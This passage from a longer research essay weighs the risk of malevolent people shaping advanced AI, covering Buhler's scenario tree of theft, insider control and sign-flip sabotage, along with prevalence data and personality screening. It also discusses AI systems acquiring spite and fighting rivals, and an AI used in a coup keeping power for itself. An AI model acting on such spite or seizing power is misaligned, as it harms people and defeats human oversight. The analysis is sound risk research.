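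An obvious weakness of the analogy is that a murderer can act alone, while mass killing has always taken thousands of people, most of them not psychopaths, and ideology is one of the main ways to recruit them. AI could reduce this difference by letting a ruler rely on fewer willing helpers. The ruler would then have less need for a shared ideology, and more would depend on what the ruler personally believes and wants. So ideology could explain past atrocities better than personality does, even if personality becomes more important in future ones. But a ruler's own fanaticism would also matter more, so malevolence would not be the only concern.

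### From a malevolent person to a catastrophe

Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, goes beyond general premises about leaders and lays out, as a tree, the steps by which things could go wrong. He imagines a well-meaning company, AliceLab, that has nearly finished Alice, an artificial general intelligence. A malevolent rival, RedQueenLab, is building its own, called the Red Queen. RedQueenLab might be a single person in a bedroom. Buhler focuses on people who value death, harm, punishment, conflict or destruction for its own sake, which is narrower than malevolence as a whole because that also includes people who simply don't care.

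The most direct path runs through an AI that does what such a person wants. There are several ways to get one.

| Route | What has to happen | Who might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised control | A key employee of AliceLab, or an official with power over it, gives Alice their own aims | Colleagues, directors, courts |
| Outside attack | An intruder corrupts Alice in a way that nobody can undo | Security staff |
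| Theft | RedQueenLab steals AliceLab's work, or gets it from someone else who did, and finishes first | Security staff, computing suppliers |
| Open competition | RedQueenLab wins the race without breaking any law | Regulators, investors, rival developers |

If the malevolent group builds its own AI, that AI must also survive, because the Red Queen would achieve little if a stronger system overpowered it at once. The table also shows that a careful employer can address only part of the problem. AliceLab could vet its staff thoroughly, and this would help against disloyal insiders and infiltrators, but it would do nothing about a malevolent founder who owns the competing company.

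A catastrophe could also happen without anyone wanting one. An AI could pick up spiteful or unforgiving preferences from the people who train or instruct it, and then get into a dispute with other powerful AI systems. Suppose an AI ranks outcomes by the formula from the previous section, adding *w* times a rival's well-being to its own. A bargain would give each of them 50 units of some resource, while a fight would leave the AI with 30 and the rival with nothing. The bargain is worth 50 + 50*w* to the AI, and the fight is worth 30. A purely selfish AI, with *w* at 0, bargains, but an AI with *w* below −0.4 fights, although it ends up with less. An unforgiving AI could also be dangerous, because it might keep punishing a rival after a misunderstanding that both sides would do better to forget.

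Buhler uses nearly the same tree for this kind of conflict, but replaces the taste for destruction with a taste for conflict. AI systems could also develop such preferences without any malevolent person being involved. A reputation for spite can help in bargaining, because others give way to avoid a fight, so training that pits AI systems against one another might reward spite. Keeping malevolent people out of the laboratory would remove only one source of this danger, though it might also make it more likely that somebody in charge looks for the problem and wants to fix it.

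Buhler also considers people whose wishes are nasty but too limited to cause a lasting catastrophe by themselves. Such a person might ask an AI to work out what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer. The answer might be worse than their original wishes, or it might equally be kinder, because nobody knows how a cruel person would change after long reflection. A technical error might also distort their wishes into something more destructive.

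Sabotage is another path. Suppose Alice tries to maximize total well-being, *W*. A saboteur who reverses the sign makes Alice maximize −*W*, so she uses all her ability to make the world as bad as possible. Buhler calls this a sign-flip attack. A malevolent rival could produce something similar by building the Red Queen as an "anti-Alice". A saboteur could do the most harm with an AI that has strong and generous values of its own, because the attack depends on Alice caring about well-being, and caring more the more individuals an outcome affects. If Alice's only goal were to follow her user's instructions, reversing it would produce a disobedient machine, which may be dangerous but would not particularly aim to cause suffering.

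Publishing scenarios like these could do harm if someone tried to carry one out, or if an ambitious person concluded that AI was the way to absolute power. This concern seems strongest for publishing technical detail.

Tyrants will already know, in general terms, that they could misuse AI, and boards and governments would struggle to guard against a danger that nobody describes. A sensible compromise is to publish the argument and the precautions, but share workable attack plans only with people who need them to build defences.

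Buhler's tree contains no probabilities, and any added to it would be guesses. Small disagreements about each step multiply into large ones about the whole path. If a path needs five things to happen and each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before, the path has about a 3 per cent chance. At 20 per cent each, the chance is about 0.03 per cent, a hundred times lower, and nobody has the evidence to choose between those figures. This is a good reason to distrust any overall estimate of the risk, but it matters less for choosing precautions, since we can tell that better security blocks theft without knowing how likely theft is.

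### Malevolent and careless controllers

A careless developer might also destroy the world, but one reason to single out malevolence is that malevolent people seem more willing to risk other people's lives. Althaus and Baumann expect them to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, which would make an AI more likely to escape everyone's control.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* describes another way malice could lead to an accident. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI and can't easily have people supervise it, so an AI with aims of its own could keep the power for itself. An attempted coup could then end in the same disaster that safety researchers fear from carelessness. A well-meaning plotter would run the same risk, but well-meaning people are presumably less likely to plot coups.

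Malevolent leaders might also be more prone to making threats. In one study that Althaus and Baumann cite, antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminal offenders as in a comparison group, and nearly half of the offenders had been convicted of robbery or extortion. This is weak evidence, because clinicians diagnose the disorder partly from law-breaking. They also cite a more relevant workplace study, in which people high in the dark triad traits used more "hard tactics" on colleagues, including threats of punishment. An office is very different from a confrontation between states with advanced AI, but a leader who enjoys making threats is presumably more likely to end up having to carry one out.

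Malevolent rulers may also try harder to make their rule permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and built monuments meant to last forever. After his death the old religion returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. The Nazis spoke of a Thousand-Year Reich. An AI that ran indefinitely and whose goals never changed could keep enforcing such a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. Humble people have a reason to keep their options open, because they recognize that they might be wrong, and careless people may not think about permanence at all.

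Malevolence, fanaticism and carelessness could all lead to lock-in, but they differ in what becomes permanent. A kind-hearted fanatic who feels certain of the truth has every reason to lock it in. Carelessness could also have permanent results, because a capable AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal.

How much this matters depends on how common each kind of disaster is. Althaus and Baumann accept that many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate. If carelessness and competition are together twenty times as likely as malevolence to cause an AI catastrophe, malevolence contributes as much expected harm as they do only if its catastrophes are on average twenty times as bad. Someone who counts suffering can easily accept that they are, but someone who counts only human extinction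 can't, because humanity is equally extinct whatever the cause.

### Extinction and suffering

Existential risk and s-risk overlap, but malevolence bears on them very differently.

| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? | Suffering far beyond anything so far? |
|---|---|---|
| A careless company's AI kills everyone | Yes | Probably not, unless the AI goes on to create beings that suffer |
| A callous dictator rules the world forever | Yes, if people lose any chance of a much better future | Possibly, if suffering is useful to the regime |
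| A sadistic dictator rules the world forever | Yes | Very likely |
| Spiteful AI systems carry out threats against each other | Possibly | Possibly |
| A cruel dictator uses AI to rule one country for 30 years, then falls | No | Probably not, though the harm would be terrible |

A sadist who controlled advanced AI would have a reason to keep people in pain, whereas an indifferent AI that destroyed humanity would not. Althaus and Baumann point out that a permanent world ruler would have nobody left to restrain such tendencies. People who worry mainly about s-risk therefore have a stronger reason to work on malevolence than people who worry mainly about extinction. The work also appeals to those who doubt that humanity's future will be good on balance, because keeping sadists away from AI is worthwhile even if they are right, while preventing extinction helps only if the future is worth having.

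An AI that got a sadist's values slightly wrong could still cause immense suffering, because causing suffering takes little precision. Creating a good future takes more precision, since an AI that got human values slightly wrong could lose most of what makes a future good, perhaps by keeping everyone safe but miserably bored. If this is right, keeping malevolent people from shaping AI would be useful even if developers never learn to control it reliably.

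However, malevolent people seem far more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than suffering on an astronomical scale. Much of the case for special concern therefore rests on extreme and improbable outcomes. Some people think we should multiply the badness of an outcome by its probability, however small. Others refuse to let tiny chances of enormous harm dominate their decisions, and they will give malevolence lower priority. Better evidence about dictators would not settle this disagreement.

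### What work on malevolence adds

Much of the danger from malevolent people would shrink if AI companies did ordinary things well, such as securing their models. A criminal who steals a model and sells it is probably a more likely threat than a malevolent person who breaks in personally. Good security stops both without the security team having to know anything about the thief's personality.

Other parts of AI governance are designed for leaders who mean well but might be hasty. Mandatory safety tests help when a chief executive would otherwise cut corners, but they do little against a patient and malevolent one, who also wants an AI that works as intended. Technical alignment can even make matters worse, because the more reliably AI does what its controllers want, the more its effects depend on their intentions. Proposals to help a trusted company win the race to advanced AI also depend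 on how well founded that trust is.

The most serious challenge to the fourth premise comes from work on power grabs. If no single person can take control of an advanced AI, malevolent people can't either, and nobody has to work out who they are. Limits on the power of any one position may be enough in practice, but they have at least two gaps. Somebody has to run and enforce them, and a malevolent person in that role could quietly weaken them. An AI could also learn spite from the people who train it, even if none of them seizes control.

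Long lists of remedies for malevolence also give reason for suspicion, because they include measures that many people already favoured for other reasons, such as better security, stable democracy and slower AI development. It would be a surprising coincidence if these were also the best defences against malevolent people. The fourth premise is easier to judge by measures that few would take without this worry, such as examining the past conduct of people who will hold unusual power over AI, or checking whether a model has picked up vindictive preferences from its trainers.

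## How common malevolent traits are among powerful people

Examining the past conduct of people who will hold power over AI is more worthwhile if malevolent people often reach such posts. Althaus and Baumann say only that people with malevolent traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. Researchers could find out more by assessing leaders directly, or by starting from the general population and working out how leaders are likely to differ. Either way, the answer depends on a chosen cut-off, because dark traits are a matter of degree. For example, "4 per cent are psychopaths" means that 4 per cent of people scored above the cut-off.

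### The general population

Most of the figures come from two studies. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of adults outside prisons and clinics. *Prevalence, Correlates, Disability, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (Stinson, Dawson and colleagues, 2008) used interviews with a representative sample of Americans to estimate how many had narcissistic personality disorder, the clinical diagnosis for extreme narcissism. The last three rows of the table come from *What is malevolence?*. The D16 is a 16-item questionnaire that measures the dark factor, D.

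| Share | Trait | Who counts | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Psychopathy | Anyone over the cut-off on whichever instrument a study used | 11,497 adults in 16 samples |
| 1.2% | Psychopathy | Anyone over the cut-off on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) or its short version | The part of those samples that raters assessed in this way |
| 6.2% | Narcissistic personality disorder | Five of nine symptoms, at least one of which caused problems | 34,653 American adults |
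| 1.0% | Narcissistic personality disorder | Five of nine symptoms, counting only those that caused distress or problems | The same survey |
| 1.9% | Narcissistic personality disorder | Rules differ between surveys | Several surveys, pooled |
| About 3% | Dark factor | An average of at least 4 out of 5 on the D16 | Visitors to the questionnaire's website |

The psychopathy figures differ partly because the studies measured psychopathy in different ways. Psychologists developed the PCL-R with prisoners, and its score includes points for juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and a varied criminal record, so people who have never been in trouble with the law tend to score low. Most of the other studies used questionnaires, with very different cut-offs. Several teams set the cut-off at 70 on a scale where the reference group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell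 curve, about 2.3 per cent of the reference group will score above 70, however psychopathic the group is as a whole. One team set it at 65, which about 6.7 per cent would exceed. Others used software to sort people into clusters and counted everyone in the cluster that looked most psychopathic.

The rate also depends on who is sampled. Sanz-García and colleagues found a rate of 8.1 per cent among university students and 1.9 per cent in community samples. Where studies reported the sexes separately, the rate was 7.9 per cent for men and 2.9 per cent for women. *What is malevolence?* prefers the 4.5 per cent figure because the PCL-R puts so much weight on crime. That criticism is fair, but seven of the 16 samples behind that figure were of students, who are a poor guide to adults in general. The 1.2 per cent figure has the opposite problem, because one of its samples was a group of Canadian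 men without antisocial or borderline personality disorder, which excludes many of the people most likely to be psychopaths.

Around 2 per cent seems a reasonable guess for the rate of psychopathy among ordinary adults, though it is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the community samples, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0 to 5 per cent. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 people in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* and found low rates under all of them.

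Estimates of how common narcissistic personality disorder is depend largely on whether the symptoms must cause distress or problems. Interviewers asked Americans how they had felt or acted for most of their lives. Stinson and colleagues diagnosed the disorder in anyone who reported five symptoms, if at least one had caused social or work problems. When other researchers reanalysed the interviews and counted only symptoms that had caused distress or problems, more than four in five of the diagnoses disappeared. The pooled figure of 1.9 per cent uses this stricter count for its largest sample.

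*What is malevolence?* argues that the stricter count is misleading for its purposes because that count leaves out narcissists whose traits never cause any trouble. These people are more likely to gain power than narcissists whose careers and marriages have collapsed. That is a fair point, but the looser rule probably includes many people who are just vain, and it still misses narcissists who have had no problems from any of their symptoms.

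Answers to single survey questions can look alarming. *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2024) reports D16 results from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. According to *What is malevolence?*, about 17 per cent of these respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked got two, and nearly 12 per cent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. In a separate German survey in 2021, about 12 per cent leaned towards agreeing that they take revenge for a serious wrong.

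Careless answers explain little of this. If 4 per cent of people clicked at random on a five-point scale, two-fifths of them would seem to agree with any statement, which would account for only about 1.6 of the 17 percentage points. A bigger problem is that people who say they want to make "some people" suffer may be thinking of a war criminal or an abusive stepfather, whereas malevolence, in the sense used here, is directed at a wide range of people.

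A high score across all 16 questions is therefore more informative. Someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one would average 4 out of 5, and about 3 per cent of visitors to the D16 website score at least that high. People who click at random average about 3 and rarely reach 4. *What is malevolence?* treats such high-scoring answers as concerning in anyone with significant influence over transformative AI. The visitors chose to take a test of their own dark side, so they may not be typical. People also tend to understate such traits in themselves, so the true share could well be higher.

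### Managers and other professionals

Sanz-García and colleagues estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 12.9 per cent in samples from organisations, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 25 per cent. The estimate comes mostly from questionnaires and combines only three samples, with 668 people in total. It is therefore weak evidence that psychopathy is nearly as common in organisations as in North American men's prisons, where 15.7 per cent of inmates in the PCL-R's reference sample reach its cut-off.

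| Sample | People | How researchers identified psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and supply professionals, Australia | 261 | Questionnaire, cut-off at 65 |
| Staff of an advertising agency, Australia | 204 | Questionnaire, cut-off above 70 |
| Managers and executives, United States | 203 | PCL-R, cut-off at 30 |

Many of these people had little power. Nearly half of the advertising staff were in low-level jobs, and fewer than one in ten were senior managers. The cut-off of 65 for the purchasing professionals was also lenient. Organisations still had higher rates than other samples when Sanz-García and colleagues accounted for the type of test used, but only three of the 16 samples came from organisations, which is too few to properly separate the effect of the workplace from the effect of the test.

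The American sample, from Babiak, Neumann and Hare's 2010 study, is the most relevant because all 203 people in it were managers or executives and none of them assessed themselves. About 4 per cent, or eight people, reached the PCL-R cut-off. This result is the source of the popular claim that psychopaths are several times as common in management as in the general population. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent.

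The usual comparison with 1 per cent of the population also makes the claim look stronger than it is. Men made up 78 per cent of the managers. At the rates Sanz-García and colleagues found for men and women, a group with that mix would have about a quarter more psychopaths than an evenly mixed one, even if psychopathy had no link to management. Babiak and his co-authors also studied managers whom companies had picked for development programmes, who may differ from other managers. Psychopaths are still probably over-represented among managers, but the evidence depends on a handful of people.

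Larger surveys compare averages between occupations. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey in which Kevin Dutton gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 5,400 people. In Britain, the ten highest-scoring occupations included chief executives, lawyers and surgeons, but also priests, chefs and civil servants. Nurses, therapists and teachers were among the lowest. In a separate survey of more than 3,300 people, managers scored higher than non-managers. Neither survey shows how many people in any occupation have extreme traits, and the results of both depend on who chose to take part.

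Some of the best data, however, show no rise in extreme narcissism with income. Stinson and colleagues found narcissistic personality disorder in 5.3 per cent of people from households with an income of at least $70,000, and in 7.4 per cent of people from households below $20,000. The difference was no longer statistically clear after they adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, and education made no difference either. The disorder also fell with age, from 9.4 per cent among people in their twenties to 5.6 per cent between 45 and 64, the ages at which people usually hold power. A household income of $70,000 does not make someone powerful, and the diagnosis requires that narcissism has caused problems. But if extreme narcissism greatly helped people in ordinary careers, one would expect it to be at least slightly more common at higher incomes.

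### Politicians

Some of the few direct measurements of people who seek public office come from Germany, where Maier and colleagues gave candidates for state parliaments a six-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and spitefulness. *What is malevolence?* compares their scores with those of German students on a longer questionnaire for D. The candidates averaged about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, a large difference.

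The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the two groups answered different questions. Most people are more willing to agree that they like to be admired than that they enjoy cruelty, so the same person will score higher on a questionnaire with milder statements. In a small test with 117 people, the six-item scale correlated at 0.66 with most of the items from a long D questionnaire. That is good for six items, but far too low to treat the two scores as interchangeable. A convincing comparison would require giving the same items to candidates and to other people of the same age and sex.

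Among candidates, personality scores do seem to be related to behavior. *Negative campaigning is "dark"* uses self-reports from 1,673 candidates for German state parliaments. Those with darker personalities ran more negative campaigns, even after accounting for agreeableness and honesty-humility. The candidates described both their personalities and their campaigns, so part of the link could come from franker candidates admitting to more of both. Attacking an opponent also falls far short of malevolence and is sometimes justified.

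Running for office also shows only that someone wants it. Many candidates lose, and a single member of a state parliament has little power. For people at the very top, researchers mostly have to rely on experts' judgements. *What is malevolence?* reports that experts tend to rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the general population, and that presidents with more grandiose narcissism tend to have a better reputation for "greatness". However, experts already know how each presidency went, so they may read vanity into an achievement, or credit a president with greatness in a crisis that his vanity helped to cause. There have also been too few presidents to test finer distinctions.

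All these figures come from democracies, mostly Western ones. *What is malevolence?* warns that in a country such as North Korea, selection for ruthlessness may be so strong that the share of malevolent people in the population hardly matters. If only ruthless people can win a violent struggle for power, the winner will be ruthless even if just one person in 1,000 is.

### Wanting power, getting it and keeping it

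A trait can make someone want power without helping them get it, or help them get it and later cause them to lose it. Studies that find more dark traits among leaders usually can't separate a trait's effects on seeking, gaining and keeping power, although each would need a different remedy.

The evidence is strongest that people with malevolent traits want power. In one study that *What is malevolence?* cites, all four dark tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger desire for power. In another study, narcissists were more likely to see their workplace in political terms, more willing to play politics and more confident that they were good at it. The link between sadism and a desire to dominate is less clear, because sadists also tend to have the other dark traits, which might explain it.

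Even a modest difference in how much people want a position can change who applies. In 2007, Carnahan and McFarland advertised for volunteers for "a psychological study of prison life", wording similar to the advertisement for the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. A second advertisement didn't mention prison. The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy. A job that promises control over others may attract a similarly skewed set of applicants before any employer chooses among them. This might apply to senior jobs in AI, though many people presumably want those for the pay or the science.

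It is harder to study how these traits affect people's chances of gaining power. Narcissists often seem charming and confident at first, which helps in an interview or an election, but people with narcissistic personality disorder have more trouble with alcohol and depression. Psychopaths' callousness frees them from some of the scruples that restrain other people, but impulsiveness holds many of them back. These advantages and disadvantages partly cancel out. In a German study that followed 1,526 people and relied on their own reports, narcissism had only a weak positive association with supervising others at work.

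Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found weak links between malevolent traits and leadership. Landay, Harms and Credé combined 92 samples in 2019 and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were very slightly more likely to become leaders and very slightly less effective as leaders. In 2015, Grijalva and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link between narcissism and becoming a leader, which extraversion seemed to explain. On average, leaders' effectiveness did not rise or fall steadily with narcissism, and moderately narcissistic leaders did better than those at either extreme.

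These results count against the idea that boardrooms are full of psychopaths. They also fit Babiak and colleagues' study, in which managers with high psychopathy scores were poor at managing people and working in teams, but did well on communication and strategic thinking. Their subordinates gave them bad reviews, but their superiors, who decide on promotions, sometimes rated them highly, perhaps because they saw little besides presentations. However, most studies in the meta-analyses looked at ordinary workplaces or students. The weak link they found could be stronger or weaker among people competing for control of a country or a leading AI company.

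The traits that help people gain power can vary with circumstances. *What is malevolence?* cites research suggesting that narcissism and extraversion are especially useful in turbulent or highly competitive times, and the political scientist Jeff Colgan's argument that revolutions favour ambitious, ruthless people who tolerate risk. Voters might also want such leaders in a crisis. If the years around the arrival of transformative AI are chaotic, evidence from stable companies could understate how common malevolent traits will be among powerful people.

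There is very little direct research on whether malevolent people hold on to power for longer, but this could matter as much as how they get it. Suppose 5 per cent of new leaders are malevolent and stay for ten years on average, while the others stay for five. At any given time, about 9.5 per cent of leaders will be malevolent, almost twice the share among new leaders. In a dictatorship the gap could be much larger, since a ruler willing to kill rivals may stay for life.

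*What is malevolence?* cites studies that link dark traits to success in political and entrepreneurial careers, and grandiose narcissism to greater well-being, which might help a person last under pressure. But narcissists often lose their appeal as people get to know them. They may lie about their achievements to get immediate praise, even though they would lose praise later if found out. These weaknesses can lead to a chief executive's dismissal if the board has that power, but a founder who controls the votes is much better protected.

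### Whether power corrupts

Dark traits could also be more common among leaders because power changes people. Bendahan and colleagues tested this in 2015 by letting some participants decide how much money they and their followers received. These leaders could raise their own pay in ways that reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders took more for themselves at the group's expense when they had more followers or more freedom to choose.

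A second experiment with 240 people followed leaders over several rounds. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power in later rounds. Leaders with a lot of power and high testosterone were the most corrupt. This is fairly good evidence that power can change behaviour, because the researchers decided how much power each leader had. But the sums of money were small and the power lasted only for the experiment, so the results show little about how twenty years in charge would change someone's character.

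Other research suggests that power brings out differences that were already there. In a study of working adults and a laboratory experiment, published in 2012, DeCelles and colleagues asked people how important being moral was to their sense of who they were. People who felt powerful acted more selfishly if it was not very important to them, and less selfishly if it was very important. On this account, a powerless person's good behaviour reveals little, because they have never had much chance to behave badly.

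The two results are hard to reconcile completely. Honesty scores and the importance people place on being moral are different measures, and the experiments gave participants different temptations. Personality traits are fairly stable in adults, so power may often change what people do without making them much more callous or sadistic. Flattery, isolation and having no one who says no could explain a good deal of bad behaviour in people with ordinary traits.

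Checking candidates before their appointment could help a lot if power mainly attracts or rewards malevolent people. If power mainly corrupts, a leader could pass every check honestly and still become dangerous, so fixed terms or a board that can object would help more. The experiments suggest that power does corrupt, and the studies of motivation suggest that it also attracts or rewards malevolent people, but nobody knows how much each effect contributes. To estimate this, researchers would have to measure people's traits before any promotions and then follow both those who were promoted and those who weren't for years.

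### A rough estimate for the people who lead AI

Australian buyers, American managers and German candidates are poor proxies for people who run AI companies. *What is malevolence?* lists the distribution of dark traits among AI developers and researchers, and among the raters who help train models, as a question for future research. These traits could be either rarer or more common in AI. Employers choose researchers largely for technical skill, which may have little to do with character. But founders don't need a boss to promote them, and a mission to save the world could attract people who want to be its saviour.

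The same essay suggests that effective altruism, a movement with some influence in AI safety, could appeal to communal narcissists because it offers them a chance to be more important and more altruistic than nearly everyone else. But it also says that most effective altruists probably have lower levels of malevolent traits than the general population.

Without direct measurements, we can still calculate what a given link between malevolence and power would imply. We define the worrying group as the 3 per cent of people who score highest on some measure of malevolence. We assume that AI leaders are the top 1 in 100,000 people on the mixture of talent, ambition, connections and luck that wins such posts. We also assume that this mixture and malevolence both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between them is *r*.

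The top 1 in 100,000 people on the mixture average about 4.48 standard deviations above its mean, and their average malevolence is *r* times that. If *r* is 0.1, leaders are on average 0.45 standard deviations more malevolent than the population. The worrying level begins 1.88 standard deviations above the population's average, which is 1.43 above the leaders' average. Leaders' malevolence varies almost as much as everyone else's, so about 7.5 per cent of them exceed that level. The table gives results for other correlations and for two other estimates of how common the trait is.

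| Share of the population above the level | *r* = −0.1 | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 8% |
| 3% | 1% | 3% | 7.5% | 16% |
| 6.2% | 2% | 6.2% | 14% | 26% |

A correlation of 0.1 is so weak that people would hardly notice it in daily life, yet it more than doubles the share of leaders above the level. A correlation of −0.1 would cut the share by about two-thirds. The meta-analyses make a small positive value plausible, but they can't rule out zero or a negative value for the people who lead AI companies. How exclusive the posts are matters less. If leaders were only the top 1 in 1,000, the share at a correlation of 0.1 would be about 6 per cent instead of 7.5.

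If five people lead the main AI projects and each has a 7.5 per cent chance of exceeding the level, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 32 per cent (1 − 0.925⁵). That chance would be 14 per cent if malevolence and power were uncorrelated, and 58 per cent if the correlation were 0.2.

This calculation treats the five leaders as independent, which they probably aren't. They may have worked together, hired one another or won the backing of the same investors. If investors favour a certain sort of ruthless founder, several leaders are more likely to be malevolent at once, and the chance of having at least one would be lower than 32 per cent for the same average risk. That chance would be 7.5 per cent in the extreme case where either all five are malevolent or none is, and could be as high as 37.5 per cent if one malevolent leader somehow kept other malevolent people out.

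The assumption of bell curves is a bigger worry. Researchers measured the correlations among ordinary people and ordinary managers, but the calculation extends them to a group that includes only one person in 100,000. The relation could easily be different in that group. A little narcissism might help someone become a manager, while a lot of it might drive away the talented colleagues an AI company needs. Or the last few steps up might reward ruthlessness far more than the earlier ones did. The 3 per cent cutoff is also arbitrary, and nobody has shown that people above it would misuse AI. The estimate shows how much a weak correlation can matter, but I would not put much trust in the 32 per cent figure.

 

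For larger groups, the correlation between power and malevolence hardly matters. Suppose that 50 engineers at a company can each copy the weights of its best model, and that they are no more malevolent than anyone else. If each has a 3 per cent chance of exceeding the level, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 78 per cent. Most such people will never steal or sabotage anything. But a company with that many people in sensitive posts has to plan for at least one of them having worrying traits, even if power neither attracts malevolent people nor corrupts anyone.

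## Measuring malevolent traits in one person

A survey can estimate fairly well how many managers are callous even if it misjudges many of them, as long as its errors in both directions roughly cancel out. But a company filling a sensitive post has to be right about one particular person, who wants the job and can usually guess which answers will help. Psychologists have tried many methods to get around this, but most are either easy for a clever candidate to fool or too imprecise to reveal much about an individual.

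### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when someone repeats it, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low is perfectly reliable and still wrong. In the standard theory of testing, a person's score is their true level plus a random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true levels. The typical size of the error is then

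standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 and a respectable reliability of 0.8, the typical error in a person's score is about 4.5 points. Someone who scores 65 could easily have a true level anywhere from 56 to 74.

Validity is harder to establish because psychologists can't observe a person's true malevolence and compare it with the test score. Instead, they correlate the score with something else, such as another measure or later misconduct at work. Low reliability limits this correlation, which can't be expected to exceed the square root of the test's reliability, or about 0.71 for a test with a reliability of 0.5.

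Experiments on faking usually report an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

### Questionnaires

A candidate can defeat an ordinary questionnaire by lying. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments in which researchers told some participants to distort their answers. Average scores on the three traits moved by 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations. Thirteen studies measured psychopathy, but only four measured Machiavellianism and two measured narcissism.

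Shifts of this size matter a lot for extreme scores. Suppose an employer worries about anyone who would score in the top 3 per cent of people answering honestly. If every candidate lowers their score by 0.39 standard deviations, about 1.2 per cent of candidates will reach that mark. If every candidate lowers it by 0.96, about 0.2 per cent will.

The employer could adjust the cutoff score to compensate for faking, which would work perfectly if everyone faked equally, because the candidates would stay in the same order. But in research on job interviews, applicants with more dark traits and less honesty-humility used more deceptive tactics and were more likely to change their tactics between interviews. A questionnaire may therefore give its worst scores to harmless people who are frank about their faults.

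*Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality* (Walker and MacCann, 2024) asked 834 psychology students to answer personality questionnaires honestly, as if they wanted a desirable job, or as if they wanted to avoid an undesirable one. Students who wanted the job lowered some scores by as much as 1.22 standard deviations. Their scores on a newer scale of Machiavellianism, the Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory, were predicted to fall too, but did not, probably because the scale also covers confidence and planning, which applicants want to show off. If so, ordinary applicants will try to score high on the scale that best describes a patient schemer.

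Narcissism may be easier to detect than psychopathy. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a simulated job application in which some people hid their unpleasant traits, while those with strong narcissistic tendencies emphasised theirs.

Real applicants probably fake less than students who are told to fake. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* covers 20 studies of people who took the same test once as applicants and once with little at stake. Their scores were moderately more flattering when they were applying. People who took the test as applicants first inflated their scores more, and their rank order changed more between the two tests. But these tests mostly measured ordinary traits, and someone with a lot to hide has a stronger reason to fake.

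Employers can warn candidates that they will check for faking. According to *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests*, warnings have a moderate effect. Software can also time the answers, but the difference in speed between honest people and people trying to look good averages only 0.20 standard deviations. Someone comparing one honest person with one faker by speed alone would pick out the faker about 56 per cent of the time.

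Some people give false answers because they deceive themselves. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, distinguishes this self-deception from faking, which is deliberate. No warning will change the answers of a communal narcissist who sincerely believes she is selfless. But self-deception is probably only part of the problem. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley thought that psychopaths could not see themselves as others see them, but several newer studies cited in *What is malevolence?* find at least partial insight. Maples-Keller (2016) tested this with 985 people by comparing how they saw themselves, how they thought others saw them and how others actually did. Other research has found that even people with a lot of dark traits rate those traits as more unlikeable than likeable. So most people with these traits could describe themselves fairly well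 if they wanted to, and they also know what to conceal.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* pooled 143 studies and found no meaningful link between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. But people who reach the top of an AI company have been selected partly for intelligence, so a malevolent person among them is likely to be clever.

### Questionnaires that force a choice

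Forced-choice questionnaires are the main attempt to make self-report harder to fake. People rank several statements that look equally good or equally bad, instead of rating each one separately. One set of three reads "I am not interested in other people's problems", "I am a loner" and "I dislike myself". A candidate can't reject all three, and it isn't obvious which one an employer would mind least.

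*Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?* (Wetzel, Frick and Brown, 2020) is one of the most careful tests of the idea, with 1,867 participants in Germany. Everyone answered a Big Five questionnaire twice, first honestly and then as if applying for a master's degree in psychology, after reading what the department wanted. One group used ordinary ratings, another ranked sets of three carefully matched statements, and a third ranked sets that sometimes included an obviously attractive option. The researchers also checked how well the scores correlated with outcomes that experts expected them to predict, such as life satisfaction.

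| Format | Rise in conscientiousness when faking (*d*) | Average correlation with expected outcomes, honest answers | The same, faked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1.62 | 0.22 | About 0.10 |
| Sets with some obvious options | 0.63 | 0.26 | About 0.10 |
| Carefully matched sets | 0.47 | 0.19 | About 0.10 |

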